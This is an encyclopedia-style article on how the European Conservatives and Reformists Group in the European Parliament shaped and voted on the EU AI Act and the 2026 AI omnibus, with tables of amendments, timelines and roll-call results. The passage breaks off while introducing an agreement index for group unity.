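# The European Conservatives and Reformists Group and the EU AI Act

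## The ECR Group, the AI Act and how the Parliament decides

The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) Group is a right-wing political group in the European Parliament, the EU's elected chamber. Its members come mostly from national conservative parties that oppose a federal Europe but would rather reform the EU than dissolve it. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. ECR members dealt with the subject from Parliament's special committee on AI, which sat from 2020 to 2022, to the "AI omnibus", the June 2026 law that postponed some of the Act's obligations. The group is usually described as favouring lighter, innovation-friendly regulation, which fits some parts of its record better than others.

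### The group and its member parties

The ECR Group began as a British project. While campaigning for the leadership of the Conservative Party in 2005, David Cameron argued that its MEPs should leave their alliance with the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, which the Conservatives thought too federalist. They left only after the European elections of June 2009. The largest founding parties were the Conservatives, Poland's Law and Justice and the Czech Civic Democratic Party. The new group released its first list of members on 22 June 2009 and met two days later. Group status brings EU funding, office space and places on committees, and the committee places matter most for legislation.

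The group's membership has changed a lot since then. The New Flemish Alliance (N-VA), a Flemish nationalist party from Belgium, joined in 2014 with several others, and for a time the ECR was the third-largest group. The British members left with Brexit in 2020. By then Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, the Sweden Democrats and Spain's Vox had joined, though Vox left in 2024.

The ECR Group held 68 of 705 seats, a little under 10%, when Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and 81 of 720, a little over 11%, when it passed the omnibus in June 2026. Law and Justice was the group's largest delegation in the Parliament that passed the Act, but since the 2024 election Brothers of Italy has been the largest, with Law and Justice second. If the group voted differently in 2026 than in 2024, part of the reason may be that its members had changed.

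The ECR Party, a Europe-wide federation of national parties founded in October 2009, is separate from the ECR Group. Meloni was the party's president from 2020 to 2025, while the group has its own chairs, currently Nicola Procaccini of Brothers of Italy and Patryk Jaki of Law and Justice. Most of the group's members come from parties in the ECR Party, but N-VA belongs to a different European party, the European Free Alliance, and the Dutch Reformed Political Party (SGP) is in a similar position. The ECR Party's president therefore does not speak for everyone in the group.

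### How a bill passes

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, must then both adopt the same text.

Parliament's committees do most of the work on a bill. The Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) committees jointly handled both the AI Act and the omnibus, because each concerned product markets as well as civil rights. Each committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who leads the work and drafts Parliament's changes, so a joint bill has two. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate on its behalf. Committee members table amendments, thousands of them on a large bill, and the rapporteurs and shadows meet to merge these into compromises that a majority will support.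 The committees then vote on the result. Once the full Parliament (the plenary) endorses the text, it becomes Parliament's mandate for negotiating with the Council.

Those negotiations, called trilogues, are closed meetings in which Parliament, Council and Commission work towards a single text. If they agree on one, it goes back to the committee, then to the plenary, and finally to the Council.

The omnibus followed this route. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament resolution that closed its reading, sets out the stages. The plenary adopted amendments in March 2026. After the trilogue, the Council's representative committed in a letter to approving Parliament's position, and in June the plenary adopted the negotiated text, which replaced the March amendments entirely. IMCO and LIBE had already backed the deal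 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). At that stage members can in practice only accept or reject the whole package, because any change would reopen the deal with the governments.

A group with about a tenth of the seats can have more influence at the committee stage than its size suggests, because every group's shadow rapporteur has a place in the negotiations. Rapporteurs have a reason to make concessions for a wide majority, since a near-unanimous committee vote strengthens Parliament's negotiators in the trilogue. Where the biggest groups disagree, a smaller one may decide the point. The ECR's bargaining position probably improved after the 2024 election, because the EPP can now also form a majority with the groups to its right. It is hard to establish how much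 of a given text a shadow rapporteur won, because the meetings are closed and compromise amendments don't record who conceded what.

The ECR Group's 81 members could not have reversed the final vote on their own. The plenary adopted the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Abstentions count for neither side. Even if all 81 ECR members had been among the 423 and had switched to voting against, the text would still have passed by 342 to 138. Each member who switches sides changes the margin by two, so a united group of 81 can reverse a result only where the margin is 162 or less, and here it was 366. Votes on single amendments can be far closer, and there a group of this size has a better chance of changing the result.

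### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers, which *AI Act* (2025), an updated briefing from the European Parliament's research service, presents as a pyramid. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems and then systems with transparency duties. Everything else is at the bottom and is not regulated by the Act. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Others fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

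The Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and certain forms of social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or character. It also restricts police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, which recognises people at a distance as they pass, for example by live facial recognition. Police may still use it for a few listed purposes, and how wide those exceptions should be was among the most disputed questions in Parliament.

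An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or under product safety law. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under product safety law, an AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems carry the Act's main burden. They must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure.

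Transparency duties are lighter and apply to many more products. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a clear label, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. AI-generated or altered images, video and audio also need machine-readable markings.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can serve many tasks. Parliament and the Council added it to the Commission's proposal. During the negotiations people mostly called these models "foundation models", and in late 2023 several governments, including Italy's, resisted binding rules for them. Under the final Act, providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss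 of human control. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces these rules.

### From the 2021 proposal to the AI omnibus

The Act took a little over three years to pass, and the omnibus about seven months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE adopt their report |
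| 14 June 2023 | Plenary adopts Parliament's mandate |
| 9 December 2023 | Trilogue negotiators reach a deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Plenary adopts the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
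| 26 March 2026 | Plenary adopts its amendments to the omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Trilogue negotiators reach a deal |
| 2 June 2026 | IMCO and LIBE approve the deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Plenary adopts the omnibus |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves the omnibus |

The case for postponement rested largely on missing technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what counts as adequate risk management, for example, and defend its answer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Many national authorities were also late.

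The new dates are in the adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The original dates are in the AI Act itself, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
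| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

Postponing the high-risk rules exempts more systems from them, because the rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

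Several of the other changes also reduce what companies have to do:

- Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where the Act had required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Some concessions for small firms, such as simpler documentation, now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves out AI that merely assists users or improves performance, provided that a failure would not endanger anyone.
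- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct reach, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
- For other products, the Commission can switch off duties in the Act that duplicate sectoral law of equal strength.
- Generators of synthetic content already on the market before 2 August 2026 had four more months to add machine-readable markings.

The omnibus gives national governments an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. It also allows more companies to process sensitive personal data where they strictly need it to find and correct bias.

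The law also transferred power to Brussels. The AI Office gained sole authority over many systems in which the same company or corporate group built both the application and the general-purpose model beneath it. It also took charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect premises and impose fines. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the final adoption, lists areas that stay with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management and the courts. Parties opposed to a more federal Europe still had reason to dislike the transfer, however much they welcomed the delays.

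The omnibus also created new prohibitions, so a vote for it was not simply a vote for less regulation. They target "nudifier" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude ones, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe connected the nudifier ban with the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Providers may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

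## What the group's negotiators asked for: amendments, speeches and statements

### The special committee on AI, 2020 to 2022

Parliament's first long discussion of AI took place in the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which started work in 2020, before the Commission proposed a law. No ECR member held office in it at the start. The European Parliament's press release *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists a chair from the liberal Renew group, Dragoş Tudorache, and four vice-chairs from the EPP and the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). Three full members from the ECR took part in the committee's final vote in March 2022: Kosma Złotowski and Adam Bielan from Poland, and Geert Bourgeois of N-VA. Karol Karski, also from Poland, attended as a substitute.

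Axel Voss of the EPP wrote AIDA's report, which was advisory. In the published version (European Parliament, 2022), he complained of a "high regulatory burden" and argued that only high-risk applications needed strict regulation. ECR members later said much the same about the AI Act, but all three on the committee abstained when it adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The other three abstentions came from Identity and Democracy, the group to the ECR's right.

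The ECR members attached no minority position to the report, so their reasons are uncertain. Voss also called for a fully harmonised digital single market and tied digital infrastructure to the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. The ECR, a conservative group that opposes a more federal Europe, could have disliked either point. The plenary adopted the resolution in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022).

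Any one member's contribution to the text is also hard to trace. According to the minutes of the last meeting (European Parliament, *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022*, 2022), the committee adopted every compromise amendment, and all the individual amendments to the same passages then lapsed. The same happened on a much larger scale with the AI Act.

### Amendments to the AI Act

The ECR had two shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act, Złotowski in IMCO and the Dutch member Rob Rooken in LIBE. *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*, from the tracking site Parltrack, lists the amendments Złotowski signed. They contain far fewer than 272 separate ideas, because he tabled many of the same changes in the transport and legal affairs committees, which only advised on the bill, and again in IMCO and LIBE. Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)*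 lists the amendments Bielan signed in the two lead committees, many of them jointly with Złotowski.

Five of the changes that one or both of them sought had quite different fates:

| Subject | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Change sought | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software that uses techniques on a list and generates outputs for objectives set by people | Software with some autonomy that infers how to reach its objectives, using the listed techniques | Autonomy and inference are part of the definition, and the list of techniques is gone |
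| High-risk systems | Every system intended for a listed sensitive use is high-risk | Not high-risk if a person must turn the system's recommendation into a decision | A narrower exception, for example for preparatory tasks, and never for systems that profile people |
| Research | No exemption | Exempt systems made solely for scientific research and development | The same exemption in almost the same words |
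| Help for firms | Governments "may" set up a central contact point | Governments "shall" do so, and firms can reach it electronically | Governments must name a single contact point and publish electronic contact details |
| Live facial recognition by police | Allowed for finding suspects, if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least three years | Delete this exception, and add one for missing persons | The exception for suspects remains, with fewer offences and a four-year threshold; police may also search for missing persons |

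The high-risk amendment would have changed the Act most. It would have exempted software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, for example, because the recruiter still makes the choice. The final Act treats such software as high-risk because ranking applicants normally involves profiling them. Companies could have an employee confirm the result in most of the listed uses, such as hiring or lending, so the amendment would have exempted much of the high-risk category. Kateřina Konečná of The Left objected even to the milder filter in Parliament's own text, saying in the plenary debate that using AI to decide on hiring or dismissal would no longer automatically count as high-risk.

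Several of Złotowski's other amendments would have reduced companies' obligations. He wanted human oversight to be compulsory only where it had a "proven added value" for safety or rights, measured by more accurate results, and he wanted authorities to have "adequate" rather than "full" access to training data. The final Act makes oversight a general requirement for high-risk systems and keeps full access. The Commission also wanted training data to be free of errors and complete, which is close to impossible for a large dataset. Złotowski proposed adding "to the best extent possible", and the final Act includes those words.

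He also proposed in March 2022 that general-purpose AI should not count as having an "intended purpose". High-risk status depends largely on a system's intended purpose, so the makers of general-purpose systems would have avoided most of the Act's duties. They would instead have had to cooperate with the companies that built products on their systems, supplying information where appropriate. ChatGPT was released some months later, and the final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

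Other amendments went in the opposite direction. Bielan proposed that anyone using an AI system to assess people or make predictions about them must tell them so. He also proposed that a person affected by an important decision made with a high-risk system should automatically receive an explanation of the AI's role and the personal data behind the decision. If the explanation didn't arrive, the person could ask for it and would get an answer within seven days. The final Act includes a right to an explanation, but people have to ask for it. Złotowski and Bielan also wanted the Commission to consider harm to the natural environment when it added new uses to the high-risk list. This would have widened the grounds for regulation, but the amendment failed.

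Both men also asked for more restriction on facial recognition than the Commission had proposed, so on this issue the group did not simply favour light regulation. Deleting the exception for suspects would have removed probably the most useful of the three exceptions for the police. But they also wanted the Act to exclude systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone.

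### How much the group won

After the committee vote of May 2023, the group claimed some of the credit for the compromise. Złotowski welcomed that it included "ECR proposals, such as regulatory sandboxes" and measures for small firms (the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*). A month later, the group said Parliament had also met its demands for research incentives and for transparency in high-risk areas (the ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*).

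The claim about sandboxes is only partly right, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already included them. That proposal let national governments decide whether to set one up, whereas the final Act requires every member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. Bielan told the plenary that the group had pressed for sandboxes in every member state, so the ECR got what it wanted on this point.

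Other groups also wanted sandboxes. During the AIDA negotiations, the Greens and a group of EPP members tabled almost identically worded descriptions of them, as the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) shows. The two rapporteurs on the AI Act, one from S&D and one from Renew, also promoted sandboxes as a benefit of Parliament's text.

The group's other successes also had support from outside the group. The industry committee, led on this file by Eva Maydell of the EPP, backed a research exemption and a definition of AI in line with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. It adopted her opinion by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). On small firms, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, called for a "permissive legislative framework" free of needless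 compliance costs, according to Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

The amendments and press releases are therefore good evidence of what ECR members wanted but not of what they achieved. The voting procedure makes their influence even harder to judge. MEPs had tabled about 3,300 amendments to the AI Act. In a draft voting list for the May 2023 committee vote, obtained by the news service Europe.Table (2023), many amendments are marked as falling if a given compromise passes. An ECR amendment that fell in this way may have shaped the compromise, or the negotiators may have ignored it.

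### The plenary debate of June 2023

Parliament debated its negotiating position on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote. The speeches in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) show how much ECR members differed in what they valued about the bill.

Speaking for the group, Złotowski compared digital technology to a medicine that has side effects but does far more good than harm. He said the group's priority had been to balance new administrative duties for companies, especially small and medium-sized European ones, with adequate protection for consumers and citizens. He also said that Europe needed the rules as soon as possible to control and understand AI.

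Rooken told the chamber that he usually opposed EU legislation but supported this bill because it protected people's rights. He compared AI to a flood that Europe could not turn back but could build a dyke against. His main concern was biometric identification in public spaces, which he opposed whether it was done in real time or later from recordings. He argued that exceptions always expand, beginning with terrorists and missing children, extending to other suspects, and ending with everyone under surveillance. After the vote, he repeated in the group's press release that Parliament should "not allow the use of facial recognition in public spaces".

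On this question Rooken was closer to the Greens and The Left than to the EPP, whose members asked for exceptions to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and catch serious criminals. He also differed from his Polish colleagues Złotowski and Bielan. They had wanted to delete the exception for suspects, but their amendment for missing persons would have created the kind of opening he warned against.

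Among the group's other speakers, Elżbieta Kruk of Law and Justice cited an open letter from AI researchers about the dangers of systems that rival human intelligence, and warned against losing control of civilisation. Her party colleague Beata Mazurek saw a chance for Polish firms in a young industry, and wanted effective protection that did not slow development. Carlo Fidanza of Brothers of Italy said the EU had perhaps gone too far too soon, but he supported binding rules because technology with possibly "dehumanising" effects must serve people. He also wanted the law to remain open to revision so that Europe would not fall behind its global rivals.

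Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia made the clearest case for lighter rules in a written statement. He wrote that the United Kingdom's approach to regulating AI cost a tenth as much as the EU's and relied on principles such as fairness and transparency rather than detailed rules. His example of excessive detail was the duty on companies to look after their staff's AI literacy, which the omnibus softened three years later. Karski, by contrast, wrote that Parliament's draft already struck the right balance between burdens on business and consumer protection.

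### The AI omnibus

By 2026 the group's new negotiators were Piotr Müller of Law and Justice, its shadow rapporteur in IMCO, and Assita Kanko of N-VA, its coordinator in LIBE. After the two committees adopted Parliament's position on the omnibus, both set out their aims in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. Müller called the text "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted to remove obligations that companies could not carry out in practice, set "realistic timelines" and leave more room for research and business use. Kanko warned that Europe would fall behind if the rules became too complex, but she also spoke of safeguarding fundamental rights and wanted a framework that was "both protective and practical".

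Neither of them gave a date. The statement shows that the group wanted more time for companies, but not how much, or whether it wanted longer delays than those in the committees' text. This was still a marked change of emphasis from 2023, when Złotowski called for rules as soon as possible.

One ECR amendment would have required the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with the major AI providers, but the committees voted it down. Müller argued that scrutiny was essential as the Commission was gaining significant powers under the Act. The proposal fits the group's wariness of Brussels better than it fits a general wish for less regulation, because it would have created a duty for the regulator.

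Negotiations with the Council broke off in late April after twelve hours. In the press release *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), Greens/EFA accused the EPP and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of using a "far right majority" to stall the talks. Kim van Sparrentak, the group's negotiator in IMCO, called it "a German EPP coup", carried out for the technology lobby and a handful of German companies. Her colleague Markéta Gregorová said the EPP and part of Renew had put industry's wish for exemptions ahead of a ban on nudifier tools.

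The Greens did not name the ECR. It may well have been part of the majority they described, because the EPP and the groups to the right of the ECR hold less than half the seats in Parliament without it. But Gregorová's remark about Renew suggests another possible source of votes, and the accusation comes from one side in a closed negotiation, so it does not establish that ECR members helped to stall the talks. The Greens also feared that the delay would endanger the whole deal, including the nudifier ban, but the negotiators reached agreement on 7 May with the ban included.

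The ECR tried once more to change the text before the final vote in June. *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, an Agence Europe report by Pisonero Hernàndez, described two of its amendments. One, to Article 2, would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. The Act already excluded such work, apart from testing in real-world conditions, so the amendment would have changed little unless it also covered those tests. The other, to Article 6, would have tied high-risk status to a genuine safety function. Złotowski had made a similar proposal in 2022, that only the "main" safety component of a product should count.

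These amendments concerned the scope of the Act and the classification of systems, not the new deadlines. Pisonero Hernàndez had reported beforehand that they would not be put to a vote if the negotiated deal won a large majority. It did, so Parliament never voted on them. The amendments were milder than the request from the Patriots for Europe, a group further to the right, that Parliament reject the deal altogether.

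Złotowski was no longer the shadow rapporteur at this stage, but he co-signed *Amendement 122* (Müller, Cavedagna and Złotowski, 2026), one of the plenary amendments to the omnibus tabled on the group's behalf. Stefano Cavedagna belongs to Brothers of Italy, so the amendment had signatories from the group's two largest delegations.

### Liability and data protection

Złotowski took a harder line on a related bill, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. He was responsible for drafting IMCO's opinion, and he rejected the whole text. He repeated his rejection in committee on 18 February 2025, when the Commission was already planning to withdraw the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. He had said after the plenary vote of June 2023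 that AI needed a legal framework that made companies and public institutions accountable, among other things, but he evidently did not think this required a further law on damages.

The Commission withdrew the directive later that year as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Parliament remains divided over it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules and Kokalari, for the EPP, answered that the AI Act was enough. The EPP, the largest group in Parliament, thus defends the same position that the ECR's negotiator took in 2025.

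ECR members have also proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the EU is revising as part of the same simplification drive. In its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the campaigning website GDPR-OMNIBUS has rated more than 1,000 amendments by their effect on privacy. Each group's score is the number of amendments that strengthen protection minus the number that weaken it. The ECR had the second-lowest score, −64, and the EPP had the lowest, −224.

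The scores partly reflect how many amendments each group tabled. The site's operators judged that 89 of the ECR's 185 rated amendments, or 48%, would weaken privacy, compared with 67% for the EPP and 42% for the Patriots. They judged that another 25 ECR amendments would strengthen it. None of those came from Sebastian Tynkkynen, the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, who tabled 25 of the amendments rated as weakening privacy. The operators are privacy campaigners, and a company that has to comply with the GDPR might say the same amendments remove paperwork.

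Even so, the contrast with the AI Act is considerable. In 2022 Złotowski proposed a recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble, calling for the "highest levels of protection" for citizens' personal data under existing GDPR rules. Four years later, many of the group's members wanted to loosen those rules. Some of the difference is due to new members such as Tynkkynen, who entered Parliament in 2024.

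## How ECR members voted, 2023 to 2026

Most ECR members voted for the AI Act in March 2024. Most abstained on the omnibus in June 2026, although it gave companies the extra time the group had asked for, and although every ECR member who took part in the March 2026 plenary vote had supported Parliament's own version of that law.

The table lists votes on whole texts in the joint IMCO and LIBE committees and in plenary. Each result gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. A dash means the table has only the overall total.

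| Date | Where | Text | All members | ECR members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Committees | Draft position on the AI Act | 83 / 7 / 12 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| 14 June 2023 | Plenary | Negotiating mandate on the AI Act | 499 / 28 / 93 | – |
| 13 February 2024 | Committees | AI Act as agreed with the Council | 71 / 8 / 7 | – |
| 13 March 2024 | Plenary | Final AI Act | 523 / 46 / 49 | 38 / 8 / 13, with 9 absent |
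| 18 March 2026 | Committees | Draft position on the omnibus | 101 / 9 / 8 | In favour, by the group's own account |
| 26 March 2026 | Plenary | Parliament's amendments to the omnibus | 569 / 45 / 23 | 74 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 June 2026 | Committees | Omnibus as agreed with the Council | 93 / 4 / 15 | – |
| 16 June 2026 | Plenary | Final omnibus | 423 / 57 / 174 | 13 / 0 / 62, with 6 absent |

### The votes on the AI Act

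The group was already divided in committee in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), the group's two shadow rapporteurs, Złotowski and Rooken, voted for the text, as did Jadwiga Wiśniewska of Law and Justice. Eugen Jurzyca voted against it, and Vincenzo Sofo, an Italian member, abstained.

The seven members who voted against wanted very different laws. Four were from The Left, including Kateřina Konečná, who thought the text too lenient on hiring software. Two were Swedish members of the EPP. One of them, Arba Kokalari, had asked for a more permissive law and later became one of the two rapporteurs on the omnibus. Jurzyca preferred the British approach to regulation, and his views were much closer to Kokalari's than to Konečná's.

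The plenary adopted the negotiating mandate in June 2023 by a very wide margin. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* gives the total but no breakdown by group. The ECR praised the result in its press release, which shows the leadership's view but not how many members shared it.

In the final vote in March 2024, 64% of the ECR members who voted supported the Act, compared with 97% in the EPP, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page on HowTheyVote.eu, which compiles Parliament's voting records. Support was also higher, at 77%, in Identity and Democracy, the group to the ECR's right, so distance from the political centre does not explain the ECR's doubts.

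Nationality explains more about how ECR members voted. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) list members by name and group but not by national party, so this table sorts the ECR members by country and adds the main party where there was one.

| Country and main party | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland (Law and Justice and its allies) | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy (Brothers of Italy) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
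| Spain (Vox) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Czechia (Civic Democratic Party) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Belgium (N-VA) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Netherlands (several parties) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sweden (Sweden Democrats) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 8 | 13 |

Poles and Italians cast 30 of the group's 38 votes for the Act. The remaining members split 8 for, 8 against and 12 abstaining, so the group's majority for the Act came almost entirely from its two largest delegations. Patryk Jaki, now a co-chair of the group, was the only Pole who abstained. Nicola Procaccini, the other co-chair, voted for the Act.

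One of the two Dutch votes in favour was probably a mistake. Dorien Rookmaker later told Parliament that she had meant to vote against. Such corrections appear in the minutes but do not change the result.

The delegations that abstained as a bloc had little else in common, so their abstentions are weak evidence that they shared an objection. Vox left the ECR for a group further to the right a few months later, while N-VA, whose three abstainers included Assita Kanko, stayed.

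### Opposite reasons for the same vote

Rooken and Jurzyca both voted against the final Act, but their earlier statements suggest nearly opposite reasons. Jurzyca had opposed the text from the start as too detailed and costly. Rooken had supported it in committee. Parliament's mandate banned live facial recognition in public places, but the final Act has the kind of police exceptions he had warned against, which is probably why he voted against the final text.

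Two members of the Greens/EFA group, Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja, also supported the Act in committee and then opposed it in plenary. Both belonged to Pirate parties, which campaign for digital civil liberties, and Breyer has long opposed mass surveillance. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against the Act, more than any other group. A vote against the Act was therefore not necessarily a vote for lighter regulation, including among the ECR's eight.

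A vote for the whole text is no easier to interpret. The member may have liked the law or only preferred it to having no law. Members also follow a group line on subjects they know little about, or support a compromise because their group's negotiator helped make it.

Votes on single provisions show more about what members wanted than the vote on the whole mandate. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 votes that the plenary held before it adopted the mandate in June 2023. Ten of them concerned Article 5, which contains the Act's prohibitions, including the limits on facial recognition. Members could support or oppose the mandate regardless of how those ten votes went, for example because they objected to the paperwork it required.

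The final vote on the omnibus is even harder to interpret, because it covered the postponement, the ban on nudifier tools and the transfer of powers to the AI Office.

### From support to abstention on the omnibus

The ECR's support for the omnibus was conditional from the beginning. The two committees approved their draft by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Piotr Müller, the group's negotiator, said the ECR had backed the file because Europe "cannot afford further delays", presumably meaning delays in easing the rules. The group added that the text would need further improvement in plenary.

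The plenary voted eight days later, holding 29 separate votes on parts of the text before adopting the whole. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2026) records 74 ECR members voting in favour, none against and none abstaining. Müller, Kanko and Złotowski were among those in favour.

Despite the unanimous result, the ECR Group said it had supported the compromise "with clear reservations" in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, a statement that apparently refers to this vote. Müller called the text "not the worst possible outcome" but said it left companies, especially smaller ones, with too much administration and legal complexity. He blamed other parties for voting down improvements, and the group accused the EPP and Renew of talking about lighter regulation without voting for it. Kanko saw some progress but wanted more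 clarity and flexibility.

Müller also compared the omnibus with migration policy, where he said the ECR had helped change the position of parts of the EPP and Renew. He wanted to do the same on economic policy. On this view, the omnibus was one step in a longer campaign, so the group had a reason not to look satisfied with it.

By June, the group had stopped supporting the law. In the debate on 15 June, Müller said the group would abstain because the omnibus did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, Agence Europe reported. The next day, 62 ECR members abstained and 13 voted in favour.

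He had made essentially the same complaint in March, so it cannot by itself explain why the vote changed. Two other explanations are more likely. One is that the March vote opened negotiations with the governments that might still improve the text, while the June vote closed them. By then the group's last amendments had no realistic chance of adoption, and it had nothing left to gain by showing goodwill. The other is that the group liked the negotiated text less than the version it had supported in March. Müller's reported remarks are consistent with both explanations.

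The other groups on the right moved in the same direction. All 83 Patriots who voted in March supported Parliament's text, but in June 51 of the 77 who voted abstained and 6 opposed the law. Europe of Sovereign Nations, a smaller group on the far right, went from 25 votes in favour and 2 abstentions to 22 abstentions and no votes in favour. Because all three groups changed course together, the cause was probably the content of the deal or the stage of the procedure rather than a dispute inside the ECR.

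No ECR member voted against the law in the final vote. Some may have backed an earlier proposal by the Patriots to reject the deal, which Parliament defeated by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The Patriots held 85 seats, so at least 50 of the 135 votes came from outside the group, but Agence Europe did not say which groups they came from.

Voting against the omnibus would have been hard to reconcile with the group's own demands. If it had failed, the first of the high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August, less than seven weeks later. Abstaining let the group criticise the omnibus as too timid without voting against longer deadlines.

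The country totals allow only a partial breakdown of the June vote by national party. All 21 Swedish members took part and none abstained, according to figures compiled from the European Parliament roll call. Since no ECR member voted against, the Sweden Democrats must all have voted in favour. Three of them had voted for the March text, including Charlie Weimers, who had voted against the AI Act in 2024. His record is consistent with a preference for lighter rules, since the law he later supported loosened the Act.

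The Polish and Italian votes are harder to separate, but most of the two countries' ECR members, taken together, abstained. The March roll call lists 18 Poles and 24 Italians from the group. In June only 19 ECR members either voted in favour or stayed away, and three of those were Swedes. At most 16 were therefore Polish or Italian, so at least 26 of the 42 abstained, assuming that they all still held their seats. Only two Czech members from any group abstained, so at least one of the three Civic Democrats either supported the law or was absent.

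### How united the group was

Political scientists often measure the unity of a parliamentary group with an agreement index. It takes the largest bloc (for, against or abstaining), subtracts half of the group's other votes, and divides the result by all the votes the group cast:

agreement index = (largest bloc − ½ × other votes) ÷ votes cast

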